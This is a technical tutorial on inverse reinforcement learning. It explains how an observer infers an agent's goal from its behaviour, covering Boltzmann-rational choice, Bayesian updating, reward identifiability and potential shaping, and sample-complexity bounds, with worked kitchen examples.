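# Identifying an Agent's Objective from Its Behaviour: Inverse Reinforcement Learning over a Set of Candidate Goals

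## What does it take to infer an objective from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number that scores how good each situation is, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. The agent being watched is the *actor*, which may be a person, a robot or a program. The *observer* is the agent that watches and tries to infer the actor's *objective*, written as a reward function. A *goal* is the special case in which the actor wants to reach one particular state or outcome.

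Economists and computer scientists came to this problem separately. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two literatures and find much the same mathematics in both. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the typical cases of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist who studies physicians' treatment decisions, and an engineer who records expert helicopter pilots. Each has a log of situations and choices, but the log does not include the rewards. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, from 2024, inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on those preferences improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

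How much behaviour the observer needs to see depends on how many objectives it considers possible, how differently those objectives would make the actor behave, and how reliably the actor pursues the one it has. Some objectives would produce exactly the same behaviour, so the observer cannot tell them apart however long it watches.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Most of this work describes the actor's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. One example is a person in a long, narrow kitchen.

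- **States** are the situations the actor can be in. Here the state is the floor tile the person is standing on.
- **Actions** are what the actor can do in a state: step left or step right.
- **Transitions** give the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a dry floor a step left always lands one tile to the left. On a wet floor it might do so nine times in ten.
- The **reward** R(s) is a number for each state. For someone who wants tea it could be 0 at the kettle and −½ on every other tile, so that dawdling costs something.
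- The **discount factor** γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward loses by arriving one step later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 now.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Some writers let the reward depend on both the state and the action. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let it depend only on the state, arguing that an observer usually has little information about what individual actions are worth and would otherwise overfit.

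A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Step left with probability 0.8 on every tile" is a policy. The value V(s) of a state is the largest total of discounted reward that the actor can expect from there on, and the *action value* Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and then acts as well as possible:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), with the sum running over the next states s′.

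Suppose the person is two tiles from the kettle on a dry floor, where each step has a reward of −½, and there is no discounting (γ = 1, which causes no trouble because the walk ends at the kettle). If the person steps left, reaching the kettle takes two steps in total, so the action value is −1. If they step right, they are three tiles away and reaching the kettle takes four steps in total, so the action value is −2.

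### The inverse problem

Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. As Ramachandran and Amir restate it, an observer must determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment.

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) made the question more precise by posing it in an MDP, where the task is to extract a reward function from observed, *optimal* behaviour. The paper covers the case where the observer knows the actor's entire policy and the more realistic one where the observer has only sample trajectories. Its motivation was partly scientific, and lecturers at McGill University (2024) still refer students to it for its examples of foraging bees and singing birds. It also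 had a practical motivation, since a machine might be able to infer what a good driver cares about from the driving when a designer cannot write it down.

Behavioural cloning copies the driver by treating the log as training examples and learning to produce the recorded action in each recorded state. (Lecture notes from Stanford University use "imitation learning" for both cloning and IRL.) Cloning needs no theory of why the actor did anything, which is also its weakness. If someone moves the kettle to the other end of the kitchen, a policy cloned from last week's behaviour will still go left, whereas an observer that has inferred that the actor wants the kettle can work out the new route.

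Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues used demonstrations to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk, then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely when it had been trained with an imitation method whose learned signal was tied to the original body. With a reward inferred by Fu and colleagues' own method, it developed a new crawling gait. The theory behind that method covers only deterministic environments and rewards that depend on the state alone. Lee and colleagues showed in 2026 how to relax those restrictions for readers of serialised fiction, where the reward for quitting can be taken as zero. Transfer is still not guaranteed, because two rewards that explain the same behaviour in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another.

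Goal recognition is a narrower problem than IRL. The observer has a list of possible goals, say the kettle and the fridge, and wants to know which one the actor is heading for. Ng and Russell's problem has no such list, and any assignment of numbers to states is a possible answer. The difference is not very deep, though, because a list of goals is also a list of reward functions, each high in one place, and the same arithmetic works for both.

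### What the observer has to bring

To infer an agent's objective, an observer needs three things besides the behaviour itself. The first is a *candidate set*, the objectives the observer considers possible; N is their number when they can be counted. The second is a *behaviour model*, an assumption about how an objective produces actions. Without one, a step to the left would not favour any objective over another. The third is a rule for weighing evidence, which turns *observations* (single actions seen in known states) or *demonstrations* (sequences of them) into a preference among the candidates.

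In the basic version of Ng and Russell's method, the candidate set contains every reward function of bounded size on the states, and the behaviour model is perfect optimality. Many candidates still fit the observed behaviour, including the reward that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains that the algorithm chooses among them by looking for the reward under which the actor's choices beat the next best ones by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards to keep the answer simple.

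The behaviour model was the fragile part, because if the actor is assumed never to err, a single step in the wrong direction permanently rules out the true objective. Ng and Russell knew this and named suboptimal actions as an important problem for later work.

### Noisy choice and Bayes' rule

Ramachandran and Amir took up that problem in 2007. Their actor usually picks good actions, and is less likely to pick an action the worse it is. Such an actor is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning it chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times the action's value, where β is a rationality parameter.

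P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b, R)), where the sum is over all actions b available in s.

Ramachandran and Amir write α for this parameter and describe it as the observer's confidence in the actor's ability to choose well. At β = 0 the actor picks at random. As β grows, it comes closer to always taking the best action. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another and taking logarithms gives a version that is easier to use:

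ln [P(a | s, R) / P(b | s, R)] = β [Q(s, a, R) − Q(s, b, R)].

Cheap mistakes are therefore common and expensive ones rare, which is at least roughly how people behave.

Econometricians already had this formula. In 1987 Rust extended it from single choices to sequences of choices, using a model in which the actor makes no mistakes. On each occasion, every action carries a bonus drawn at random from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the actor takes the action with the highest total value, including the bonus. The choices look random because the observer cannot see the bonuses. In another model, from machine learning, the actor gets extra reward for keeping its choices unpredictable. Kang proves that the two models, suitably scaled, yield the same policy from the same reward, so a log of states and actions cannot show which model is true.

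Ramachandran and Amir themselves interpret the randomness as error, but they compute Q as if the actor will choose perfectly from the next step on, even though in their model it keeps making mistakes. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum causal entropy IRL, in which the action values account for the actor's later randomness. Rawat and Rust describe this "soft" form of Q as the prevalent one in IRL today.

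To weigh the evidence, Ramachandran and Amir use Bayes' rule. The observer starts with a prior P(R), its probability for each candidate before it has seen anything. After k observations its *belief* is

P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ, R).

The sign ∝ means that the observer divides by the total at the end, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the terms assumes that the actor is pursuing its reward and not merely exploring, and that it keeps to one policy throughout, without learning or changing its mind. A person who goes for the kettle, remembers there is no milk and turns round breaks the second assumption.

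The prior represents what the observer knows about the objective apart from the behaviour. For a short list of goals, it is a list of probabilities. For reward functions over many states, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior if the observer knows nothing, a prior concentrated near zero if most states probably do not matter, and a prior with peaks at both extremes if a few goal states stand out.

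*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) infers a probability distribution over rewards and argues that a single answer would usually claim too much. In its example, a world with four states, the same policy makes sense whichever of three states the actor values most. The paper also tests the approach on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. The actors were two deliberately imperfect programs, one that had stopped learning a little short of the best policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian inference recovered the rewards with substantially smaller error than Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies. This is decent evidence that allowing for mistakes helps when the actor makes them, though results from programs in random worlds are weak evidence about people. Later work has built on the paper's sampling method, including *Walking the Values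 in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which extends the approach to continuous spaces.

### The kettle and the fridge

A helper watches a person in the narrow kitchen, which has a kettle at the left end and a fridge at the right. The person is somewhere in between and wants one of them, but the helper does not know which, so there are N = 2 candidate goals. At each step the person moves one tile towards the goal with probability 0.8 and one tile away with probability 0.2, so a single number specifies the behaviour model.

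That number corresponds to a particular β. Let every tile except the goal cost ½, as before, with no discounting. A step the wrong way wastes ½, and undoing it wastes another ½, so the right and the wrong action differ in value by exactly 1 wherever the person stands. The log-ratio formula then gives

β × 1 = ln (0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The person's behaviour depends on β and the value difference only through their product, so someone with twice the step cost and half the β would walk in the same way. The lack of discounting also affects behaviour. If γ were below 1, the value difference would shrink with distance from the goal, and someone far away would wander more.

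A step to the left has probability 0.8 if the person wants the kettle and 0.2 if the person wants the fridge, so it multiplies the odds for the kettle by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A step to the right divides them by 4.

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula is easy to leave out, but leaving it out here changes the answer. Suppose the person is two tiles from the kettle and three from the fridge. A step left has an action value of −1 under the kettle objective and −2½ under the fridge objective, so with β = ln 4 the exponentials are 1/4 and 1/32. Their ratio is 8, but dividing each by its denominator, 5/16 for the kettle and 5/32 for the fridge, gives the correct ratio of 4. Ramachandran and Amir combine all the denominators into one constant in their posterior, which is valid only if the denominators are the same for every candidate.

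Suppose the helper starts with a probability of 0.5 for each goal, and the person steps left. The helper multiplies 0.5 by 0.8 for the kettle, which gives 0.40, and 0.5 by 0.2 for the fridge, which gives 0.10. Dividing each result by their total, 0.50, gives a probability of 0.8 for the kettle and 0.2 for the fridge, so the odds in favour of the kettle have risen from even to 4 to 1.

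## Which objectives can behaviour never tell apart?

A second step to the left would raise the odds for the kettle from 4:1 to 16:1, and the helper can become as sure as it needs to be by watching long enough. This works because someone who wants the kettle walks differently from someone who wants the fridge. If two objectives lead to exactly the same behaviour, every observation multiplies the odds between them by 1, so watching longer doesn't help.

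An objective is *identifiable* if enough observations of the given kind would single it out. This definition assumes unlimited data, so identifiability depends only on the candidate set, the behaviour model and the situations in which the observer sees the actor. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term *partial identifiability* for the usual case, in which several rewards remain equally plausible given the data.

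### Rewards that explain any behaviour

The zero reward fits any behaviour because it gives every policy the same total. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it trivial and notes that there are other trivial rewards. A reward of 7 in every state is one example. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe another kind of reward that can fit any behaviour. In its simplest form, it is 1 for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for any other action.

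The *feasible reward set* is the set of all reward functions under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. It always contains the zero reward. If it contains two rewards, it also contains their sum, because a policy that is optimal for both is also optimal for their sum. Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule picks one member of this set, but the behaviour gives no reason to prefer it to the others. Estimating the set from a limited log is a separate problem.

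A Boltzmann-rational actor reveals more about its reward than a perfect one, because the frequencies of its choices show how much better one action is than another as well as which is best. If the reward were zero everywhere, such an actor would choose all actions equally often, so a person who steps left eight times in ten rules that reward out. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the constant-reward example has left the false impression that rewards are never identifiable. This all depends on the noise having the assumed form, and even then some very different rewards would produce the same behaviour.

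### Potential shaping

Reward shaping is the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learning program. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer uses a *potential* Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The reward here may depend on the state s, the action and the next state s′. Suppose we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − …, and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). (If the path ends, Φ must be zero at the final state.) The agent is already in s₀ and cannot change that term, so it has no reason to change its behaviour.

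A kitchen with three tiles in a row shows how misleading this can be. The door is on the left, the table in the middle and the kettle on the right. The person can step left or right, a step left at the door runs into the wall, and the walk ends at the kettle. Let γ = ½, let R be 1 for reaching the kettle and 0 otherwise, and let Φ be 4 at the table and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | R | R′ | Action value under R | Action value under R′ |
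|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, left into the wall | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| Door to table | 0 | 2 | ½ | ½ |
| Table to door | 0 | −4 | ¼ | −3¾ |
| Table to kettle | 1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |

Under both rewards, stepping right is better by ¼ at the door and by ¾ at the table, even though R′ looks like the objective of someone who loves the table and hates the kettle. A perfect actor therefore walks to the kettle under either reward. A Boltzmann-rational actor's choice probabilities depend only on differences between action values, so it makes the same mistakes at the same rates under both.

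Without the −Φ(s) term, the added reward can change which policy is optimal. If a designer gave a reward of 2 for every step from door to table and no penalty for leaving the table, a person at the table could collect a discounted total of 4/3 by walking back and forth forever, but only 1 by going to the kettle. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to additions that do not come from a potential. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any transformation other than potential-based shaping and positive linear changes, such as doubling every reward, may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the decision process.

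### Behaviour in every possible task

Watching the agent in more than one task removes much of this ambiguity. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split an agent's reward into an intrinsic part θ, which stays the same across tasks, and a known part that depends on the task. When a driver parks a car, for instance, the task reward is for getting into the space, and θ includes courtesy to other drivers. They call two intrinsic rewards *behaviourally equivalent* if they give the same optimal policies for every environment and every task reward. They prove that two rewards on states are equivalent if and only if they differ by the same constant in every state.

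Adding a constant c to the reward of every state adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Candidates that differ by more than a constant can be separated by some task. Suppose one candidate values a quiet street 2 more than a busy one, and another values it 3 more. If a task adds a reward of 2½ for taking the busy street, the driver would take it under the first candidate but not the second. The known task reward also fixes the scale of θ. Without task rewards, a perfect actor would behave the same way if all its rewards doubled.

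Potential shaping does not contradict this result, because the result covers only rewards that depend on a single state. The shaping term depends on two states unless Φ is constant.

An observer that picks the wrong value for the remaining constant will still predict the right behaviour in every task, so Amin and colleagues call this ambiguity "merely representational". They remove it by setting the reward of one reference state to zero. However, adding a constant can change behaviour when a task can end. In the original kettle-and-fridge kitchen, each tile except the goal has a reward of −½. Adding ½ to those tiles, but not to whatever follows arrival, makes every reward zero, so the person has no reason to go anywhere.

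### What a single environment leaves open

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much an observer can learn from one environment when the actor is *entropy-regularised*, meaning that it gets a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. A parameter λ sets the size of the bonus and plays the part of 1/β. Let V(s) be the actor's value with the bonus included. The actor's policy then satisfies

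λ ln π(a | s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) − V(s),

and solving for the reward gives

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′).

With enough data the observer knows π and T, and Cao and colleagues assume that it also knows γ and λ, but it does not know V. Their first theorem is that every choice of V gives exactly one reward, and that this reward produces the observed policy. Two such rewards differ by a shaping term averaged over the next state. The actor's choices depend on both what it gets now and what it expects later, and one policy in one environment is not enough to separate the two.

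Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 40 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing 10 are the values of V, one for each state.

Economists often supply the missing numbers by assumption. If the observer fixes the reward of one action in every state, say zero for quitting, the equation determines V and therefore every other reward. Kang calls this the anchor-action assumption and credits the classical identification result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). The observer cannot test this assumption from behaviour. If the reward for quitting is actually 5, the observer will infer a wrong reward that still fits the log perfectly.

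A better remedy is to observe the agent pursuing the same objective under a second discount factor. In the three-tile kitchen, R and R′ predict the same behaviour at γ = ½. If the person becomes less patient, so that γ falls to ¼, and the rewards stay the same, stepping right at the door is better by 3/16 under R and by 15/16 under R′. A noisy actor would therefore hesitate at the door far more often under R than under R′.

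Cao and colleagues' second theorem generalises this. Two policies for the same reward, under different discount factors or transition probabilities, determine the reward up to a constant if the pair of environments is *value-distinguishing*. This means that only a constant adjustment to the rewards can be a shaping term in both environments at once. This condition usually holds when the actions have sufficiently varied effects. For a class of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, two discount factors are always enough.

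They also ran a small numerical test on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave their program the exact policy for γ = 0.95 and ran it from six different starting points. Each time it found rewards that closely reproduced the policy but were wrong. More data on that policy could not have helped, because the program already had it exactly. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the program recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

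This illustrates the theorem well but does not show how the method would perform on a real log, where the observer has to estimate the policies. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are poorly conditioned, small errors in the policies become large errors in the reward. An observer will also rarely see the same person act under two known discount factors, though a change of environment, such as a moved kettle, is easier to find.

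### Which decision processes permit identification

Sometimes the layout of the environment prevents identification. Suppose a kitchen island has four tiles around it, and a person must move one tile clockwise or anticlockwise at each step. An extra reward on two opposite tiles then arrives every second step whatever the person does, so it doesn't affect their behaviour at any discount factor. If the person can stand still on some tile, they no longer have to alternate, and the extra reward starts to affect their choices.

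Kim and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2021 for entropy-regularised actors that take a fixed number of steps in deterministic environments. They call a model *weakly identifiable* if behaviour determines the total reward of each trajectory, up to a constant for each starting state, and *strongly identifiable* if behaviour determines the reward of every action in every state, up to a single constant.

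With certain outcomes and a single starting state, weak identifiability always holds. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the observer can work out the totals from the frequencies. The observer can recover individual rewards from these totals only if the trajectories are varied enough. Kim and colleagues show that if the actor can get from any state-action pair to any other, the model is strongly identifiable for a long enough horizon exactly when no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. All loops around the island have even length, so the island model is not strongly identifiable. Adding a single place where the actor can stay put would make it so, because this creates a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer a mouse's preferences from its path through a maze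 to let the mouse stand still.

One environment is enough here, although Cao and colleagues needed two, because the actor has a deadline. An actor considers only the immediate reward when it has one step left, but also considers later rewards when it has ten. If the reward function does not change over time, comparing the actor's behaviour in these two cases separates immediate from future reward, much as a second discount factor does.

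Randomness in the environment can also prevent identification. In a counterexample from Kim and colleagues, every action leads to a uniformly random state. One state has a reward 10 higher than the others, but no action makes reaching it more likely, so the actor behaves as it would if all states had the same reward. Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to random environments in which each state offers at least as many independent actions as there are possible next states. They also note that the reward of a state the actor cannot reach can never be identified. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition for identifying a reward from two actors, and a negative result for environments with exogenous variables, which the actor does not influence. For example, a person's walk to the kettle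 or the fridge will not show that they love sunshine if the weather has no bearing on which they choose.

### Which ambiguities matter

An observer usually wants the reward in order to use it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares the ambiguity a data source leaves with the ambiguity a later use can tolerate. Ambiguity is harmless for a given use if any two rewards that would have produced the same data give the same result in that use.

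If the inferred reward is used to compute the best policy in the same environment, nearly all the ambiguity is harmless. According to Skalse and colleagues, behaviour from a perfect, Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised actor is enough to infer a suitable reward. This is of limited use, because in an unchanged environment the observer could often just copy the actor, although knowing a suitable reward lets it avoid the actor's mistakes.

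Using an inferred reward in a new environment is much riskier. When rewards may depend on where an action leads, a Boltzmann-rational policy cannot distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping or by what Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between possible next states while keeping the average the same. Suppose that on a wet floor a step succeeds nine times in ten, and otherwise the person slips and stays put. A reward of 1 for succeeding and 0 for slipping averages 0.9, as does a reward of 0 for succeeding and 9 for slipping. Both produce the same behaviour on the wet floor, but on a dry floor, where nobody slips, the first gives 1 for every step and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the inferred reward can take any average value.

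Making the reward depend only on the state and action rules out redistribution, but shaping can still lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes. Suppose R′ from the three-tile kitchen gives a reward of 2 for a step right at the door, wherever the step leads, and a chair is then placed between the door and the table, blocking that step. Under R, a person at the table still walks to the kettle. Under R′, each push against the chair earns 2, and pushing forever is worth 4 after discounting. Going back to the door is therefore worth −4 + ½ × 4 = −2, which is better than the −3 for going to the kettle. An observer that had settled on R′ would expect the person to go back to the door and push against the chair forever.

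Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that guaranteeing a learned reward will work under arbitrary new transitions and safety constraints requires identifying the reward up to a constant. They also found that Cao and colleagues' result, that shaping is the only ambiguity, depends on the particular entropy bonus. It can fail for other kinds of randomness, or when the actor must respect safety constraints. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses the more modest goal of making a reward work in one particular new environment, and gives a condition under which a reward that fits two actors will do so.

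### A finite list of candidates

Most of these difficulties come from allowing every possible reward function. Kim and colleagues define identifiability relative to a chosen family of rewards, and a finite candidate set is a small family. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that restricting the rewards to a family keeps only the members of the feasible set that are also in that family. The observer can then identify the objective if each pair of candidates predicts different action probabilities in at least one state that the observer sees often enough, without recovering a reward value for every state. That state can be different for each pair.

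This is a much weaker requirement, but the list excludes some objectives that the data could not rule out. If R is on the list and R′ is not, the observer will never consider R′, even though the behaviour fits it just as well.

Whether the helper can tell two goals apart also depends on what it can see. Suppose a cupboard stands one tile to the right of the kettle in the original kitchen, and the helper's view stops short of both. On every visible tile the person steps left with probability 0.8, whether they want the cupboard or the kettle, so the helper can't learn which they want, however many walks it watches. With a clear view of the cupboard tile, it could see whether the person stops there or goes on.

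When two goals predict the same behaviour, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. If a tin of tea stands on the same tile as the kettle, and the helper starts with a probability of 0.3 for the kettle and 0.1 for the tin, the odds between them will stay at 3 to 1, however confident the helper becomes that the person does not want the fridge. A helper that only has to clear the way to that tile can treat the two as one candidate, but one that means to hand the person the object they want will have to guess or ask.

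## How many observations single out one objective among N candidates?

If two candidates predict different behaviour somewhere the observer can see, watching for long enough will separate them. *Sample complexity* is the number of observations the observer needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability, for instance to name the right objective in 99 cases out of 100. For a finite candidate set, this number grows with the logarithm of N, and it depends much more heavily on how similar the two most similar candidates are. (Candidates that vary continuously, and so cannot be counted, need other methods.)

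### An actor that never errs

Suppose the actor always takes an action that is optimal for its objective. Each observation then eliminates every candidate for which the observed action would not have been optimal. For example, a visitor walks to one of 1,024 rooms in an office building, taking ten turns at corridors that each fork in two. Each turn rules out half of the remaining rooms, so ten observations identify the destination. In general, if each observation halves the set of candidates, log₂ N observations, rounded up, are enough to identify the objective.

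Actors' behaviour is usually less informative. If the same 1,024 rooms lie along one straight corridor, each step past a door eliminates only one room, so an observer needs 1,023 steps to be sure that a visitor wants the last one. A more typical case lies between these two. Suppose that any two of 1,000 candidates require different actions in half of the states, and that the observer sees the actor in states picked at random. Each observation then has a 50% chance of eliminating any given wrong candidate. After n observations, the expected number of wrong candidates remaining is 999/2ⁿ, which first falls below 0.01 at n = 17. An observer who could choose the states would need fewer observations.

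### How quickly evidence accumulates

With a noisy actor the observer can't eliminate anything outright, but it can keep a running score. In the kitchen, each step multiplies or divides the odds for the kettle by 4, so their logarithm rises or falls by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the person does want the kettle, the average change per step is

0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 ≈ 0.83.

This average is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the action probabilities P under the true candidate and Q under the rival:

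D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)], where the sum runs over the actions a.

D is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two candidates predict the same probabilities. Otherwise, the log-odds in favour of the true candidate rise by D per observation on average, and after n observations the rival's probability has shrunk roughly like e^(−nD). Statisticians call this *posterior concentration*.

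Someone who wants the kettle will typically take eight of ten steps to the left and two to the right, which puts the odds at 4⁶ = 4,096 to 1 in favour of the kettle. But about one time in 38, the person takes five steps each way, and the helper is back at even odds.

With more than two candidates, each rival has its own divergence from the truth, and the closest rival sets the pace. Suppose the helper adds the zero reward as a third candidate, a person who wants nothing in particular and steps left or right with equal probability. If the person really wants the kettle, the log-odds against the wanderer grow by only 0.19 per step:

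0.8 ln (0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln (0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

After eight steps to the left and two to the right, the odds against the fridge being the goal are 4,096 to 1, but the odds against aimless wandering are only about 7 to 1. Ruling out the wrong goal takes far fewer steps here than confirming that the person has a goal at all.

### When to stop watching

The helper could decide in advance how many steps to watch and then choose the goal the person moved towards more often. With 11 steps, it would be wrong 1.17% of the time. A twelfth step doesn't help, because it can only change the result by producing a tie. With 13 steps the error rate is 0.70%, so 13 is the smallest fixed sample that keeps the error below 1%.

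For a fixed sample, the error does not shrink at the rate D. The helper goes wrong when the observed steps are at least as probable under the rival as under the truth, which means that the product of the ratios Q/P is at least 1. Its square root is then also at least 1, so the probability of this happening can't exceed the average value of the square root. For independent observations, that average is a product of n equal factors:

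error ≤ (Σ √(P(a) Q(a)))ⁿ = (√0.16 + √0.16)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ ≈ e^(−0.22n).

If the two candidates aren't mirror images of each other, some other power between 0 and 1 may give a tighter bound than the square root. The best rate that any such power gives is called *Chernoff's error exponent*, and in the long run no fixed-sample rule beats it. The bound is loose for small samples. At n = 13 it only guarantees an error below 5.5%, which is about eight times the actual error.

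A better plan is to update the odds after each observation and stop when they reach a threshold in either direction. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced this method as the sequential probability ratio test. For an error of at most 1%, the threshold is 99 to 1. The helper's odds can only be powers of 4, so it has to wait for 256 to 1, a lead of four steps.

The lead is the number of steps to the left minus the number to the right, so the helper can read it from the person's position without counting steps. The helper waits until the person is four tiles from where they started. The odds are then exactly 256 to 1, and the helper is wrong once in 257 cases, or 0.39% of the time.

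By Wald's lemma, the average number of steps before the helper stops equals the person's average total progress divided by their average progress per step. When the helper stops, the person is four tiles closer to their goal with probability 256/257 and four tiles further away with probability 1/257, for an average progress of 3.97 tiles. Average progress per step is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 tiles, so the average number of steps is 3.97/0.6 ≈ 6.6.

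This is about half the 13 steps that the fixed sample needs, with a lower error rate. The saving comes from the easy cases. In 41% of walks, the person goes four tiles without turning round and the helper can stop watching, but in about 5% the helper has to watch for more than 13 steps. For very small error rates, the saving approaches a factor of about 3.7 in this example, which is the ratio of D to Chernoff's exponent.

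Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. Their theorem covers two fully specified hypotheses. With more than two candidates, an observer can still wait until one leads every rival by the required odds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this takes the fewest observations on average.

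### A thousand candidates

With N candidates there are N − 1 rivals, any of which might come out ahead of the truth by luck. The probability that at least one does is no greater than the sum of their individual probabilities. This is the *union bound*. If each rival's chance is at most e^(−Cn), the observer keeps the total error below δ by taking

n ≥ [ln (N − 1) + ln (1/δ)] / C.

The number of candidates appears only inside a logarithm, because every additional observation shrinks all the rivals' chances by the same factor.

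Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and any two call for different actions in half of the states. The actor again takes the right action with probability 0.8, and the observer sees the actor in randomly chosen states. Half of the observations can't separate a given pair, so the factor per observation is the average of 1 for those observations and 0.8 for the rest. That average is 0.9, so C = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. For a 1% error, the formula gives 110 observations, or 175 with a million candidates.

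This is an upper limit on what a sensible observer needs. To find a lower limit, the usual tool is Fano's inequality. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call it perhaps the most versatile and widespread tool for proving that no algorithm can do better than a certain amount. An observer facing N equally likely candidates starts with ln N nats of uncertainty. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which the data reduce that uncertainty, and an observer that is rarely wrong must have removed nearly all of it. In the simple form that Scarlett and Cevher state first,

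error ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2) / ln N,

where I is the mutual information between the true candidate and the observer's answer. I can't exceed the information in the observations themselves. A sharper form works out exactly how much uncertainty an error rate of ε leaves:

Suppose an agent has one of N equally likely objectives, and an observer identifies it from the agent's behaviour with error probability ε. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on I, the mutual information in nats between the objective and the observations: I ≥ ln N − h(ε) − ε ln (N − 1), with h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln (1 − ε).

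The term h(ε) is the remaining uncertainty about whether the answer is right. The last term accounts for the cases where the answer is wrong and any of the other N − 1 candidates could be the true one. For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the requirement is 6.908 − 0.056 − 0.069 = 6.783 nats.

An observation with two possible actions can carry at most ln 2 = 0.693 nats, and the actor's noise removes h(0.2) = 0.500 of that, leaving at most 0.193 nats per observation. Dividing 6.783 by 0.193 gives just over 35, so the observer needs at least 36 observations. The simple form gives a lower bound of only 32. Without noise, ten well-chosen observations would have been enough.

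The observer needs at least 36 steps, but 36 may not be enough. Venkataramanan and Johnson (2017), in *A strong converse bound for multiple hypothesis testing*, argue that a method based on testing one hypothesis against another can always replace Fano's inequality and give a tighter limit. In this example, a direct count also gives a higher limit. A record of n steps is one of 2ⁿ sequences of lefts and rights, and the observer has to assign each sequence to one candidate. Each candidate therefore gets 2ⁿ/1,000 sequences on average, and these have to cover 99% of the behaviour of an actor with that objective. The binomial probabilities make this impossible until n is roughly 70. The number of steps required in a fixed sample therefore lies between about 70 and 110, at least if the candidates are as well spread out as these are.

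*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) also uses extended versions of the inequality to limit how fast a Bayesian posterior can concentrate. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) applies the inequality to an observer that must also learn from trajectories what the actions do. It constructs a large family of problems that are hard to tell apart and derives a lower bound of order n log n on the number of samples, where n is the number of states. Many of those samples are needed to learn the environment, so the bound doesn't apply to a helper that already knows how the kitchen works.

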